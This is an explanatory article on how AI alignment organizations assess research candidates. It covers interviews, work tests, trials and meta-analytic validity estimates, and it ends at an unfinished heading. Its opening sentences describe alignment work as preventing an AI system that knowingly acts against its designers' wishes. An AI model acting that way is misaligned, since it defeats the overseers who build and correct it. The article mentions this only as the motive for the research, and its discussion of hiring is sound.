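# How AI alignment organizations assess research skills when hiring

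## What do alignment organizations need to find out about a candidate?

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what their builders and users want. One failure they try to prevent is a system that "knowingly acts against the wishes of its designers", as DeepMind put it in an older recruitment post. They try to train systems not to do this, to detect it when it happens, and to limit the damage. Most of them run experiments on AI models, which takes programming as well as ideas. Hiring organizations try to measure both, using timed tests, coding assessments, interviews, past papers, references and paid trials.

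### Employers and roles

Several AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, have their own safety teams. Independent evaluators test the companies' models. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that former OpenAI researcher Beth Barnes founded in 2022. Research nonprofits such as FAR.AI, in Berkeley, run their own experiments. Some governments have their own institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. Funders such as Coefficient Giving also hire people who can tell promising grant proposals from weak ones. *AI safety technical research*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, also lists universities and warns that research jobs in the field "can be very hard to get".

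A research scientist chooses questions, designs experiments and interprets the results. A research engineer builds the software for the experiments and often runs the experiments too. A research analyst gathers evidence and writes up what it means for a decision, usually with little programming. This title is more common at funders and policy organizations.

The formal requirements differ accordingly. FAR.AI, in its advertisement *Research Scientist*, asks for a PhD or several years of research experience, and for a leading or senior part in machine-learning projects. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) sets a lower academic bar: a bachelor's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus three years in software development, machine-learning engineering or research. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across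 most intellectual work.)

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team now distinguishes less sharply between scientists and engineers. In early 2025 it invited applications for two separate roles. By the summer of 2026 two of its members, Farquhar and Shah (2026), described a single job in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, "member of technical staff", which some people do with more of an engineer's bent and others with more of a scientist's. They add that a researcher on the team has to be a fairly skilled engineer anyway. Candidates can therefore expect questions about code whatever the job title.

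### The qualities employers want

In 2026, BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs AI safety courses, published a summary of conversations with more than ten hiring managers at safety organizations. The managers struggled most to find people who can own and lead work without much help and who care about the risks from AI. They wanted a strong track record, but it could be a few impressive projects instead of a long career, and it did not have to be in AI safety.

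John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 for MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new alignment researchers. They considered research taste, the ability to judge which research questions and experiments are worth pursuing, the most essential skill and the hardest to teach. Some jobs need more of it than others. MATS calls people who quickly run experiments within an existing research programme "Iterators", and people who start new programmes "Connectors". Technical employers strongly preferred Iterators at the time, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work.

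Engineering skill covers more than writing correct code. BlueDot describes a good engineer as someone who can turn vague requirements into a working system in an unfamiliar setting. MATS found that people at the largest AI companies also need to find their way around huge shared codebases. Engineering skill still matters when AI tools write the code, because experienced engineers notice and correct bad designs, while junior engineers often accept them and build something that a colleague later has to rewrite.

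Employers look for people who need little mentoring, because a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops. Most also look for clear writing. FAR.AI wants scientists who can explain new methods to technical and non-technical audiences, and BlueDot's ideal research lead can take a study from the first question to an account of the findings that outsiders understand. Google DeepMind's team encourages applicants to add a two-paragraph note in "simple blunt language" on why they would fit and why they want to join, which gives it an early sample of their writing.

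Organizations also need to find out about mission alignment, meaning how far a candidate shares their concern about risks from advanced AI. Farquhar and Shah put it first among the things they look for, ahead of agency and teamwork. Their team members accept that AGI might come soon, that it could threaten humanity's existence, and that they have a responsibility to act, though they disagree about the details and the best plan. Farquhar and Shah value this agreement because they think people who share a purpose get more done together. BlueDot's reason is that small safety organizations cannot match the pay of big technology companies and need people with some other motive. This does not hold for every small organization, since METR's *Careers* page promises base salaries competitive with those of top AI labs.

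Both sets of interviews are small, and both publishers could benefit from the findings. BlueDot ends its summary by recommending its own course as a signal of motivation, and MATS concludes that fellowships like its own play a crucial role in hiring. Still, their account of what employers want agrees well with what Farquhar and Shah ask for when they hire.

### Why these qualities are hard to see

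No quick test measures research taste, because a research project takes months and its outcome depends on much besides the researcher. An experiment that finds nothing may reflect a bad idea, a bug in the code, or a good idea that happened to be wrong. A success may owe a lot to the supervisor who suggested the question. MATS's interviewees complained that even a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision. An afternoon of interviews is even less likely to reveal the difference.

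Alignment adds a further difficulty because much of the work concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. Farquhar and Shah say their team often chooses projects based on conceptual arguments about future systems, because they expect many results from current systems not to carry over. It may take years to learn whether a choice was good. They also concede that this focus has probably made the team late to some useful work on present-day AI. An experienced team can evidently misjudge what is worth doing and find out only afterwards. When hiring, it looks for the same judgement in candidates it has known for a few hours.

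Employers do not always agree on what they are looking for. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 article, draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and 7 organization leaders and recruitment specialists. One interviewee, who matches candidates with employers, had to screen people for "taste" and "judgment" with no shared definition of either. Mission alignment poses a similar problem, and Farquhar and Shah find it especially hard to assess from a CV. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice measured familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had joined, and whether they knew the vocabulary. Candidates can be familiar with the community without being very concerned about AI, and the reverse is also possible.

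### The usual order of stages

Hiring rounds generally start with the cheapest assessments and end with the most expensive. The organization first reads applications, then narrows the pool with a coding screen (a short timed programming test, often scored automatically) or another brief work test (a time-limited task resembling the job). Some organizations add a take-home test, which candidates complete on their own computers with no interviewer watching. Interviews come next. Some rounds end with a work trial, a paid period in which the candidate does real or realistic work before the organization decides whether to hire them. Many employers also ask for references, which are assessments by people who have worked with the candidate, usually late in the process.

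Employers use the quickest assessments first because they have too many applicants to interview or trial them all, so they decide about most applicants with the least information. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes one organization that received 670 applications for a single post. Accounts of reading time in the article range from 30 seconds to about five minutes per applicant, so reading all 670 applications would take between 6 and 56 hours. Interviewing each applicant for an hour would take one interviewer almost 17 working weeks, and giving each a two-day trial would take 1,340 days of candidates' time.

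The table compares the hiring stages that three employers describe publicly. METR's column comes from its careers page, FAR.AI's from its research scientist advertisement, and Google DeepMind's from Farquhar and Shah. A dash means the employer does not mention the stage, though it may still use it.

| Stage | METR | FAR.AI | Google DeepMind's AGI safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of applications | — | — | CV and a short note |
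| Coding screen | Yes | 72-minute programming assessment | — |
| Take-home | One or more | — | — |
| First interview | — | — | Short screening interview |
| Main interviews | Technical and behavioral | Two, with technical staff | About four, held remotely |
| Final stage | In-person work trial, typically about 2 days | Paid work trial, up to 1 week | Team-matching interviews |

METR tells candidates to expect "a combination or subset" of its hiring stages, and it pays for work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions. FAR.AI varies its process with the seniority of the job. For the job advertised as *Senior Research Engineer*, it adds a short screening call and lengthens the trial to one or two weeks. Google DeepMind's team designed its screening interview so that long practice would not help much, and it lets candidates use coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct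 code) in every engineering interview. The team's process usually takes at least a couple of months from application to offer.

### Many applicants, empty posts

Employers report a shortage of staff even though hundreds of people apply for one job. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), whose title means roughly "$500,000 a year and still no takers", is a Chinese account of a Business Insider story from August. METR then had 35 staff and was offering up to $503,000 a year. Barnes told Business Insider that she would like a team many times larger, and that METR could raise the money but was limited by a lack of people. METR's fundraising supports her claim about money. It reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over the previous half-year, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

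Demand for AI auditors may well grow. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, describes proposals to require outside audits of the largest AI developers. A Massachusetts bill would require a compliance audit every year and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks roughly every four months. Irwin reports that too few people have the skills to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many realize. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, told Irwin that the obstacle is serious but probably not insurmountable.

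Both can be true partly because the applicants and the vacancies do not match. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organizations on 17 June. Only 6%, about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count is a rough guide because it leaves out the big AI companies and unadvertised jobs, but it fits MATS's explanation that senior people are scarce. Organizations without enough of them cannot train juniors, MATS argues, so they turn juniors away and keep looking for senior people. MATS also found that some larger organizations had room to train newcomers but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount.

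Employers' caution may also play a part. Some interviewees in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had met organizations that openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a wrong hire. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The article mostly concerns jobs outside research, so it is weaker evidence about research posts. The employers in the article also disagreed about the applicants. One routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance, while others found that many applicants could not do the work when tested.

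Most applicants may not be good enough, or employers may fail to recognize many who are. Interviewing employers cannot settle which is true, because employers never see how the people they rejected would have done. A better approach is to check whether the scores employers give candidates predict how well those candidates later perform.

### Measuring whether a test works

Predictive validity is how closely scores at selection track later performance. To measure it, an organization compares candidates' scores with ratings of their work after, say, a year on the job. It can do this only for the people it hired, whose scores vary less than those of all applicants, and this range restriction distorts the result.

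Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, a number from -1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures rise and fall together. Zero means no linear relation. Suppose four hires scored 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a work test. The correlation is 1 if their managers later rate them 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order, and -1 if the ratings are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Now suppose the ratings are 2, 1, 4 and 3. The test gets the broad order right but reverses two neighbouring pairs. Multiplying each person's distance from the average score (75) by their distance from the average rating (2.5) gives 7.5 for each of the four people, or 30 in total. The squared distances add up to 500 for the scores and 5 for the ratings. The correlation is 30 divided by the square root of 500 × 5, or 30/50 = 0.6.

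Four people can be ranked in 24 ways, and 5 of those give a correlation of 0.6 or more, so a worthless test would do this well about one time in five. This matters because small samples are common in this field.

If the correlation between candidates' scores and their performance is 0, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates will do better work half the time. With a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 60% of the time, and with 0.5, to about 67%. These figures assume that scores and performance follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve.

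Some organizations report a different number, the AUC (area under the curve). In hiring, this is the chance that a random selected candidate scored higher than a random rejected one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. If an organization selects two people, who scored 80 and 60, and rejects three, who scored 70, 50 and 40, there are six pairs of one selected and one rejected candidate. The selected candidate scored higher in five pairs, all except 60 against 70, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

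An AUC of this kind measures how well test scores match the organization's own decisions, and doesn't directly measure how anyone performed afterwards. If an organization selected people purely by their test scores, the AUC would be 1 even if the test had no connection with research ability.

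## What does research on hiring say predicts job performance?

Psychologists have been checking hiring methods against later job performance since the early 1900s. The textbook method is a predictive study, which correlates applicants' scores with the ratings supervisors later give those who were hired. Because this is slow, most researchers instead run a concurrent study, in which they test current employees and compare the scores with supervisors' current ratings.

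A single study is weak evidence, because the typical one covered only 40 to 70 employees. If a test's true correlation with performance is 0.3, a study of 55 people can easily find anything from 0.04 to 0.52 by chance. Until the late 1970s, psychologists believed these differences meant that the same test worked well in one workplace and badly in the next. Meta-analyses, which average the results of many samples, then showed that much of the variation was due to chance. Small samples are an even bigger problem for alignment organizations that want to check their own hiring. METR, for example, has 35 staff, which is fewer than the typical study covered.

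### Two sets of estimates

The best-known summary of this research is *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998). It covers 19 hiring methods and for two decades was the standard source for claims about which ones work. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2021; printed in the Journal of Applied Psychology in 2022) re-examined the underlying meta-analyses and lowered most of the estimates of how well each method predicts job performance, some by a lot.

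The table gives both estimates of each method's correlation with job performance. The correlations vary between workplaces, so the last column gives the value that Sackett and colleagues expect about 90% of workplaces to exceed.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Low-end value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
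| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | -0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | -0.07 |
| Job tryout | 0.44 | No estimate | — |
| References | 0.26 | No estimate | — |
| Years of education | 0.10 | No estimate | — |

Psychologists call a work test a "work sample." Schmidt and Hunter give the example of an applicant repairing a series of faulty electric motors, and note that such tests suit only people who already know the job. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a fixed guide. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and gives an overall impression at the end.

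A job tryout differs greatly from the work trials in alignment hiring. The employer hires people with minimal screening, watches them for six to eight months, and dismisses those who fall short. Schmidt and Hunter warn that supervisors dislike dismissing marginal performers and tend to lower the standard instead. Sackett and colleagues traced the 0.44 validity estimate for job tryouts to a 1972 technical report on hiring in the petroleum industry, found no description of how it was obtained, and declined to use it. The estimate is therefore no guide to what METR learns from a two-day trial.

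The estimate for references is also old. It predates a wave of American lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s, after which many employers would confirm only a former employee's job title and dates of employment. Schmidt and Hunter stress that the estimate for education compares people who have applied for the same job, such as applicants for semi-skilled manual work with nine years of schooling and others with twelve. It therefore does not tell an alignment team how much weight to give a PhD.

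Experience seems to matter mainly early in a job. In one analysis that Schmidt and Hunter cite, experience correlated 0.33 with supervisors' ratings among workers with no more than five years on the job, and further years added little. The revised figure of 0.07 is so low partly because it measures the experience that applicants bring with them, which is what an employer needs to know about. The older data compared people by how long they had been in their current job.

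### How hiring hides a test's value

Range restriction makes a test look weaker than it is, because when all the new employees have similar scores, differences in their performance come mostly from other things. There is a formula for the size of the effect:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, r′ is the correlation among those the employer hires, and u is the standard deviation of scores among the hires divided by the standard deviation among applicants. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. On a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.

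The formula comes from splitting performance into two parts, assuming that scores and performance have a straight-line relation and measuring both in standard deviations among applicants. One part is predicted by the score and has a standard deviation of r. The other is unrelated to the score and has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of 1 − r². Hiring by score reduces the first part's standard deviation to ru and leaves the second part unchanged. The total variance of performance among the hires is therefore r²u² + 1 − r², and the correlation is ru divided by the square root of that total.

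Suppose the correlation among applicants is 0.4 and the hires' scores vary half as much as the applicants' scores. The top of the fraction is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The bottom is the square root of 1 − 0.16 + 0.04, or about 0.94. The employer would see a correlation of about 0.21 among its staff and might conclude that the test was hardly worth running. But the test is used to choose among applicants, and the correlation among them is nearly twice as high.

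The more selectively an employer hires on a test, the weaker the correlation between test scores and job performance looks among the people it hires. Sackett and colleagues calculate that u, the standard deviation of scores among hires divided by that among applicants, is 0.60 if an employer hires the top half of applicants purely by test score and 0.41 if it hires the top tenth. If r, the correlation among all applicants, is still 0.4, the employer that hires the top tenth would see a correlation of only 0.18.

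### Why the estimates fell

Researchers who know u can solve the formula for the correlation among applicants. But they seldom know u, because most studies report how much the employees' scores vary and have no information about the applicants. Meta-analysts therefore used to take u from the few studies that reported it and apply the same correction to all the others.

Sackett and colleagues argue that this was a mistake. The studies that report u are predictive ones, where the employer may have used the test to choose people. In a concurrent study, the employees were hired some other way, perhaps through an interview, and took the test only later. Hiring narrows the spread of their test scores only to the extent that the test and the interview pick out the same people. If the two correlate at 0.5, about the highest correlation Sackett and colleagues could find between different kinds of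 hiring method, and the employer hires the 30% who rank highest in the interview, u is still 0.90. It would be 0.52 if the employer had hired by the test itself. In a follow-up article, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put the share of concurrent studies at about 80%, so most of the evidence had received a large correction for a small narrowing of scores.

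Corrections raised Schmidt and Hunter's figure for cognitive ability tests, which measure general reasoning and are similar to IQ tests, from an average raw correlation of 0.28 to 0.51. The first correction was for noise in the performance ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee agree only moderately, with a correlation of perhaps 0.6, and dividing 0.28 by the square root of 0.6 gives 0.36. The correction for range restriction then raised 0.36 to 0.51. It assumed that employees' scores varied only 67% as much as applicants' scores, but the figure was 94% across 264 later studies with a comparable procedure. Sackett and colleagues kept the correction for noisy ratings, dropped the one for range restriction, added some other meta-analyses, and got 0.31.

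Besides range restriction, newer meta-analyses account for some of the changes in the table. The estimate for work samples fell furthest, from 0.54 to 0.33, because a meta-analysis of 54 studies replaced a review that predated meta-analysis. The estimate for structured interviews fell by only 0.09, which moved them into first place. A newer meta-analysis had found a higher raw correlation for them, and this made up for some of the lost correction.

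Structured interviews rank first on average, but they can still predict performance poorly in a particular organization. Sackett and colleagues put their average correlation with job performance at 0.42 and expect the correlation to lie between 0.18 and 0.66 in 80% of settings. A structured interview at the bottom of that range would predict performance slightly less well than the average unstructured interview. Some of this variation probably comes from the quality of the interviews, since employers write their own and some take more care than others.

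### The critics' reply

Several psychologists think Sackett and colleagues went too far in reducing corrections for range restriction. In a formal critique, *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) identify conditions under which range restriction matters even in concurrent studies. A later commentary, *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, objects to treating missing information about applicants as evidence that there was no restriction to correct.

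*Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring* (Cucina and Hayes, 2023) cites perhaps the hardest evidence to reconcile with the revision, an older meta-analysis in which the raw correlations for ability tests were almost the same in predictive studies (0.23) as in concurrent ones (0.21). If range restriction were much more severe in predictive studies, their raw correlations should be clearly lower. This is a good argument, though not a decisive one. In some predictive studies the employer never saw the scores, so it could not have used them to choose whom to hire. Applicants may also try harder on a test than employees who are taking it as a favour to a researcher, which could raise the correlation in predictive studies and offset some of the effect of range restriction.

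In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett and colleagues replied that they favour correcting whenever the necessary information exists and object to corrections made without it. They had also tested how much correcting would change their results. When they assumed noisier ratings and fairly severe restriction in every study (a correlation of 0.5 between the test and the real basis for hiring, with only 5% of applicants hired), the estimate for ability tests rose from 0.31 to 0.36. They say a large effect would require a correlation above 0.7 and an employer that hires no more than 10% of its applicants.

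The critics are probably right that the estimates are a little low without a correction. But they would only return to 0.51 if the typical employer in these studies had been extremely selective and had selected on something very like the test, which seems unlikely.

### Should employers test cognitive ability?

Schmidt and Hunter treated ability tests as the primary hiring method and every other method as a supplement. They favoured the tests partly for their 0.51 correlation with job performance, but also because they are cheap, work for people with no experience, and predict how much people learn in training.

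The revised figures weaken the case for ability tests, and newer data weaken it further. Schmidt and Hunter's estimate came from studies that are now at least 50 years old. Sackett and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century that found a correlation of 0.23 between ability tests and job performance, which moves the tests from fifth place to twelfth on their list. They also calculated the effect of dropping the ability test from a set of six common hiring methods. The set's combined correlation with performance falls from 0.66 to 0.46 using the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 using the new ones.

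An employer has to weigh that small loss against the effect on who gets hired. In the figures that Sackett and colleagues collected, White test-takers outscore Black test-takers on ability tests by an average of 0.79 standard deviations. The gap is 0.23 in structured interviews. It is 0.67 in work samples, not much better than in ability tests, which matters for organizations that rely heavily on work tests.

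Cucina and Hayes defend ability tests by criticizing how studies measure performance. Nearly all these studies use supervisors' ratings, which depend on office politics and on how much of the work a supervisor sees. When researchers instead watched people carry out tasks from their job and scored the results, ability predicted performance much better. In one set of older studies with about 3,300 workers, ability correlated at 0.49 with scores on these hands-on tests and at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. The gap was wider in a large US Army project, where ability correlated at 0.63 with technical proficiency and at 0.15 with a measure drawn from supervisors' and colleagues' ratings. However, the measure of proficiency included written knowledge tests, and people who do well on one written test tend to do well on another.

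Sackett and colleagues answer that a hands-on test measures the best a person can do for an hour while being watched, whereas a rating reflects what the person does over months of ordinary work. Cucina and Hayes doubt that the two are so distinct, since personality also predicts hands-on results. Both sides can be right about the data, but an employer still has to decide which kind of performance it is hiring for. In research, it presumably wants both, meaning someone who can solve a hard problem and will keep working on it through months without results.

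Employers who skip ability tests still partly measure ability when they use job knowledge tests or work samples. Cucina and Hayes calculate that job knowledge tests correlate with ability at 0.50, and Schmidt and Hunter give 0.38 for work samples. An alignment organization that already uses a coding screen and a work test has therefore measured a fair amount of ability, so a separate ability test would add less information than its correlation of 0.23 or 0.31 with job performance suggests.

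### What a correlation of 0.3 is worth

When an employer chooses one person from many applicants, the expected gain in performance over choosing at random is proportional to the correlation between the assessment and performance. An assessment with a correlation of 0.3 therefore gives 30% of the gain that a perfect one would, even though it leaves 91% of the variance in performance unexplained.

Schmidt and Hunter's formula for the gain multiplies three numbers: the correlation between scores and job performance (r), the spread of performance among applicants, and the average score of the people hired, in standard deviations above the applicants' average. If an organization hires the top scorer of 50 applicants and scores follow a bell curve, that person will on average score about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. Their expected performance is therefore about 2.25r standard deviations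 above the average applicant's.

If the correlation is 0.3, the expected gain over random choice is about 0.67 standard deviations of performance. The organization can expect the person it hires to perform at about the 75th percentile of applicants, compared with the 50th if it picked at random. Using the revised estimates, the expected percentile would be about the 67th with an unstructured interview (0.19) and the 83rd with a structured one (0.42). Schmidt and Hunter report that in professional and managerial jobs, one standard deviation of performance equals about 48% of an average worker's output. If this held for the job in question, a correlation of 0.3 would yield about 32% more output than random choice for each year the person stayed.

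The calculation assumes that performance rises linearly with scores, even among the highest scorers, and that r is the correlation in this group of applicants. It also assumes that the top scorer accepts the offer. If that person declines, the second-highest scorer of 50 is on average only 1.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected gain shrinks by almost a fifth. Small organizations that compete with the large AI companies for the same people will often lose their top scorer.

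The gain also depends on how selective the employer can be. If it has to hire half its applicants, the people it hires will score an average of only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the same test gives about a third of the benefit it would when hiring one applicant from 50. Having many more applicants increases the gain only modestly. With 670 applicants for one post, as one safety organization had, the top scorer would be about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Going from 50 applicants to 670 is therefore worth about as much as improving the test's correlation with job performance from 0.3 to a little over 0.4, and improving the test may well take less work than reading another 620 applications.

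Even a method that works on average will often fail in individual cases. If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, the top scorer of 50 applicants still has roughly a one in four chance of doing worse than the average applicant would have. An organization that makes two or three hires a year would therefore need many years of results to clearly tell a good method from a worthless one.

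### How far this applies to research jobs

Schmidt and Hunter say their conclusions apply mainly to the 62% of American jobs that are of medium complexity, meaning skilled manual work and mid-level office work. They reported higher correlations for ability tests in professional and managerial jobs (0.58) than in medium-complexity jobs (0.51), but both numbers include the disputed correction. Alignment research is very different from the jobs that supplied most of the data.

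The biggest difficulty is measuring job performance. Supervisors agree with each other less when rating people in complex jobs (an average correlation of 0.48, according to figures cited by Sackett and colleagues) than in simple ones (0.60). Statisticians can adjust for this disagreement but not for supervisors who agree and are wrong, which is the more serious risk in research. After a year, a supervisor can tell whether a researcher finishes experiments, writes usable code and is pleasant to work with, but it may take much longer to learn whether the researcher's ideas were good. A hiring method could therefore predict first-year ratings very well and still fail to identify people who make discoveries.

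The evidence should therefore apply better to some alignment jobs than to others. A research engineer who builds experimental tools, or what MATS calls an Iterator, produces work that a supervisor can judge within months. Supervisor ratings are a much less reliable measure of performance for people who start new research programmes, and nothing in these meta-analyses shows that interviews or work tests can identify such people.

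Research output may also be very uneven, with a few people producing most of the important results. The 2.25r calculation assumes that performance follows a bell curve. If it doesn't, a hiring method's value depends on whether it finds the rare exceptional person. An average correlation across all employees doesn't show this, because the method could predict performance better or worse at the top than in the middle.

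Applicants for research jobs have usually been heavily selected already by universities, earlier employers and their own sense of what they are good at. The range restriction formula applies to this selection too. If applicants to an alignment team vary only 60% as much in cognitive ability as the applicants behind the 0.31 estimate, the correlation falls to about 0.19. Ability may matter just as much for the work, but a test would distinguish less well between these applicants because most of them would score high.

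That structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones is probably the safest finding for alignment organizations to use. Researchers compared both kinds of interview against the same flawed supervisor ratings, so the flaws are less likely to explain the gap. Structured interviews also predicted performance better in both of the meta-analyses that Sackett and colleagues combined, by 0.37 to 0.27 in the older one and 0.45 to 0.18 in the newer. More generally, the methods near the top of their list involve doing or discussing something close to the job itself, while tests of general traits rank lower. For an alignment team, this favours questions and tasks from its own research over puzzles, personality tests and open-ended chats.

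## What does a short timed work test show?

Work tests suit jobs made up of short tasks. A research project takes far longer than any test, so an employer has to pick a part that fits into a few hours and hope that people who do it well would also do the rest well. The revised validity estimate for work samples, 0.33, comes mostly from jobs very unlike research.

Organizations in AI safety and related fields rely on work tests anyway. *High-impact roles hire differently. Here’s what you need to know*, a 2026 guide for applicants from 80,000 Hours, reports that nearly all the organizations the site works with use them. Many of these employers give the test right after they first read applications, so the results determine who gets an interview.

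### From charity research to AI safety

The practice spread through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has close ties to AI safety. GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones, was an early user. By 2019, it was asking applicants for research jobs to listen to a recorded interview and write formal notes on it (3 to 8 hours), answer a question its own staff had already worked on (about 2 hours), and review some evidence and reach a conclusion (about 10 hours). GiveWell explains on its current jobs page that it often can't learn enough about what people can do from interviews and application forms, and that the exercises have helped it find former teachers and journalists whom a CV screen might have rejected.

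Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, borrowed some of these tests from GiveWell when it hired research analysts in 2018. Muehlhauser, who managed the hiring round, describes it in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting*. Applicants who passed a CV screen took three paid work tests at home, then had an interview and usually a three-month trial. A new test, used at the third stage, imitated evaluating a possible grant.

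The hiring team found the GiveWell tests fairer and more reliably informative than the grant test. GiveWell had refined them for years, and the markers knew what a good answer looked like. The grant test was more relevant to the job and gave the team some evidence about who would fit, but it may have unduly rewarded people who already knew certain ideas. The team had expected this problem but hadn't had time to develop a better test.

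Muehlhauser spoke more frankly about the third test in a discussion under *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a 2019 post by a rejected applicant for effective altruism (EA) jobs. He said that someone who scored very well had a decent chance of being a good fit. When someone got a medium or low score, the team often had no idea whether they would be a good fit, because people could do badly for many reasons unrelated to the job. He thought the whole process probably rejected a lot of suitable people, and that it would be hard to accept more of them without also accepting many more unsuitable ones.

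A test can be useful and still screen out many suitable people. Suppose 100 people take a test, and 20 of them would do the job well. Of those 20, 10 score high, and so do 8 of the other 80. If the employer continues with only the 18 high scorers, the share of suitable candidates rises from 20% to 56%, but the employer has also turned away 10 of the 20 suitable people.

High test scores didn't guarantee a job either. Open Philanthropy hired four of the twelve people who had done well enough on the tests to reach the trial. It hired a fifth person without a trial because of outstanding test results. Some of the other eight in the trial might have succeeded with more training, which Muehlhauser admits the organization wasn't ready to provide.

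Other employers copied the approach without waiting for evidence that it worked. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a nonprofit with offices in Berlin, read the research before hiring an operations analyst and a research analyst. It found that work tests were rated far lower in a 2016 update of Schmidt and Hunter's study than in the original. The foundation used them anyway, partly because Open Philanthropy did and partly because it seemed like common sense that people who do well at a job's tasks will do well at the job.

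### How employers build and mark a test

*Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (Hunt, 2021), an interview with a recruiting manager at Open Philanthropy, explains how the organization designs work tests. Staff think of a small task or project they might give a new employee. The first test checks a baseline, such as clear writing. Later tests allow a wider range of answers, so candidates can show judgement and creativity. Today, a research applicant at Coefficient Giving might have to build a cost-effectiveness model from a set of documents, while a communications applicant might draft a reply to a journalist.

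New tests often have faults that their authors don't notice. Open Philanthropy started paying people to try out its tests, and sometimes went through several versions in a year before it was satisfied. The Effective Altruism Foundation had an employee in a similar job take its operations test, which also gave the markers a benchmark. It had two outsiders try the research tests. It still concluded that it should have told candidates more clearly what a very good answer required.

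Markers usually work from a scoring guide, which lists what a good answer contains. For research jobs, GiveWell looks for a clear conclusion and reasoning that a reader can follow and check. At the Effective Altruism Foundation, the future supervisor marked one subtask at a time across all the candidates, so a candidate's strong first answer was less likely to influence the mark for their second. Another person judged each submission as a whole, in case the separate marks had missed something.

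Most of these employers also hide the candidates' names. Hunt stopped asking for cover letters partly because applicants formatted them in ways that made them hard to anonymize. The Effective Altruism Foundation hid names because it was hiring from a small community and expected to know many of the applicants. The balance of men and women stayed fairly constant through its hiring round, but the foundation had no comparison group, and it later heard of evidence that anonymous marking can lead employers to hire fewer women. Hiding names removes the influence of the name but not other differences in scores, such as the large racial gap in work samples.

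Employers then need a rule for deciding who advances. Open Philanthropy generally required candidates to meet a standard it had set in advance, which stops markers from lowering the standard for a weak group. This doesn't work for a new test, because staff haven't yet seen enough answers to know what a good one looks like. The Effective Altruism Foundation instead added up weighted scores from the application and the test, and used the total to inform its decision. A test can eliminate most of the people who take it. When Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, hired a research communicator, 24 of about 145 applicants took a two-hour test and only five advanced.

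Hunt reports that impressive CVs predict test results surprisingly badly. Open Philanthropy takes this as a reason to trust the tests over the CVs. It may be right, but CVs would also predict test results badly if the CVs were informative and the tests were poor. The Effective Altruism Foundation found something similar for its research job, but not for its operations job. Scores from its first stage, which combined a CV, written answers and a reasoning test, had a correlation of -0.06 with the research tests (nine people) and 0.57 with the operations test (seven people). These figures are weak evidence because so few people took the tests and range restriction weakens any correlation.

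### How time limits change a test

Without a time limit, a test partly measures how much free time people have. Two applicants had spent 16 and 22 hours on their applications when Open Philanthropy rejected them after the note-taking test, according to their comments and records in *After one year of applying for EA jobs*. Another person finished both the notes and a charity evaluation in about 8 hours. These totals probably don't cover exactly the same things, but the difference is large for a task that GiveWell expected to take 3 to 8 hours.

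The Effective Altruism Foundation gave its research candidates one assignment with a two-hour limit and another with no time limit, to compare the two. It had worried that time pressure would produce terrible answers, but it saw little sign of this and now leans towards using only timed tests.

It noticed that candidates had too much to do to aim for more than good enough answers, and it considered setting fewer tasks to see who could do excellent work. Other employers overload candidates on purpose. 80,000 Hours explains that tests often contain more than anyone can finish because real jobs do too, and the employer wants to see what people do first. That seems sensible for an analyst with a deadline. But a researcher may also need to work on one odd result for a week, and a crowded two-hour test doesn't measure that patience.

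### A research proposal in four hours

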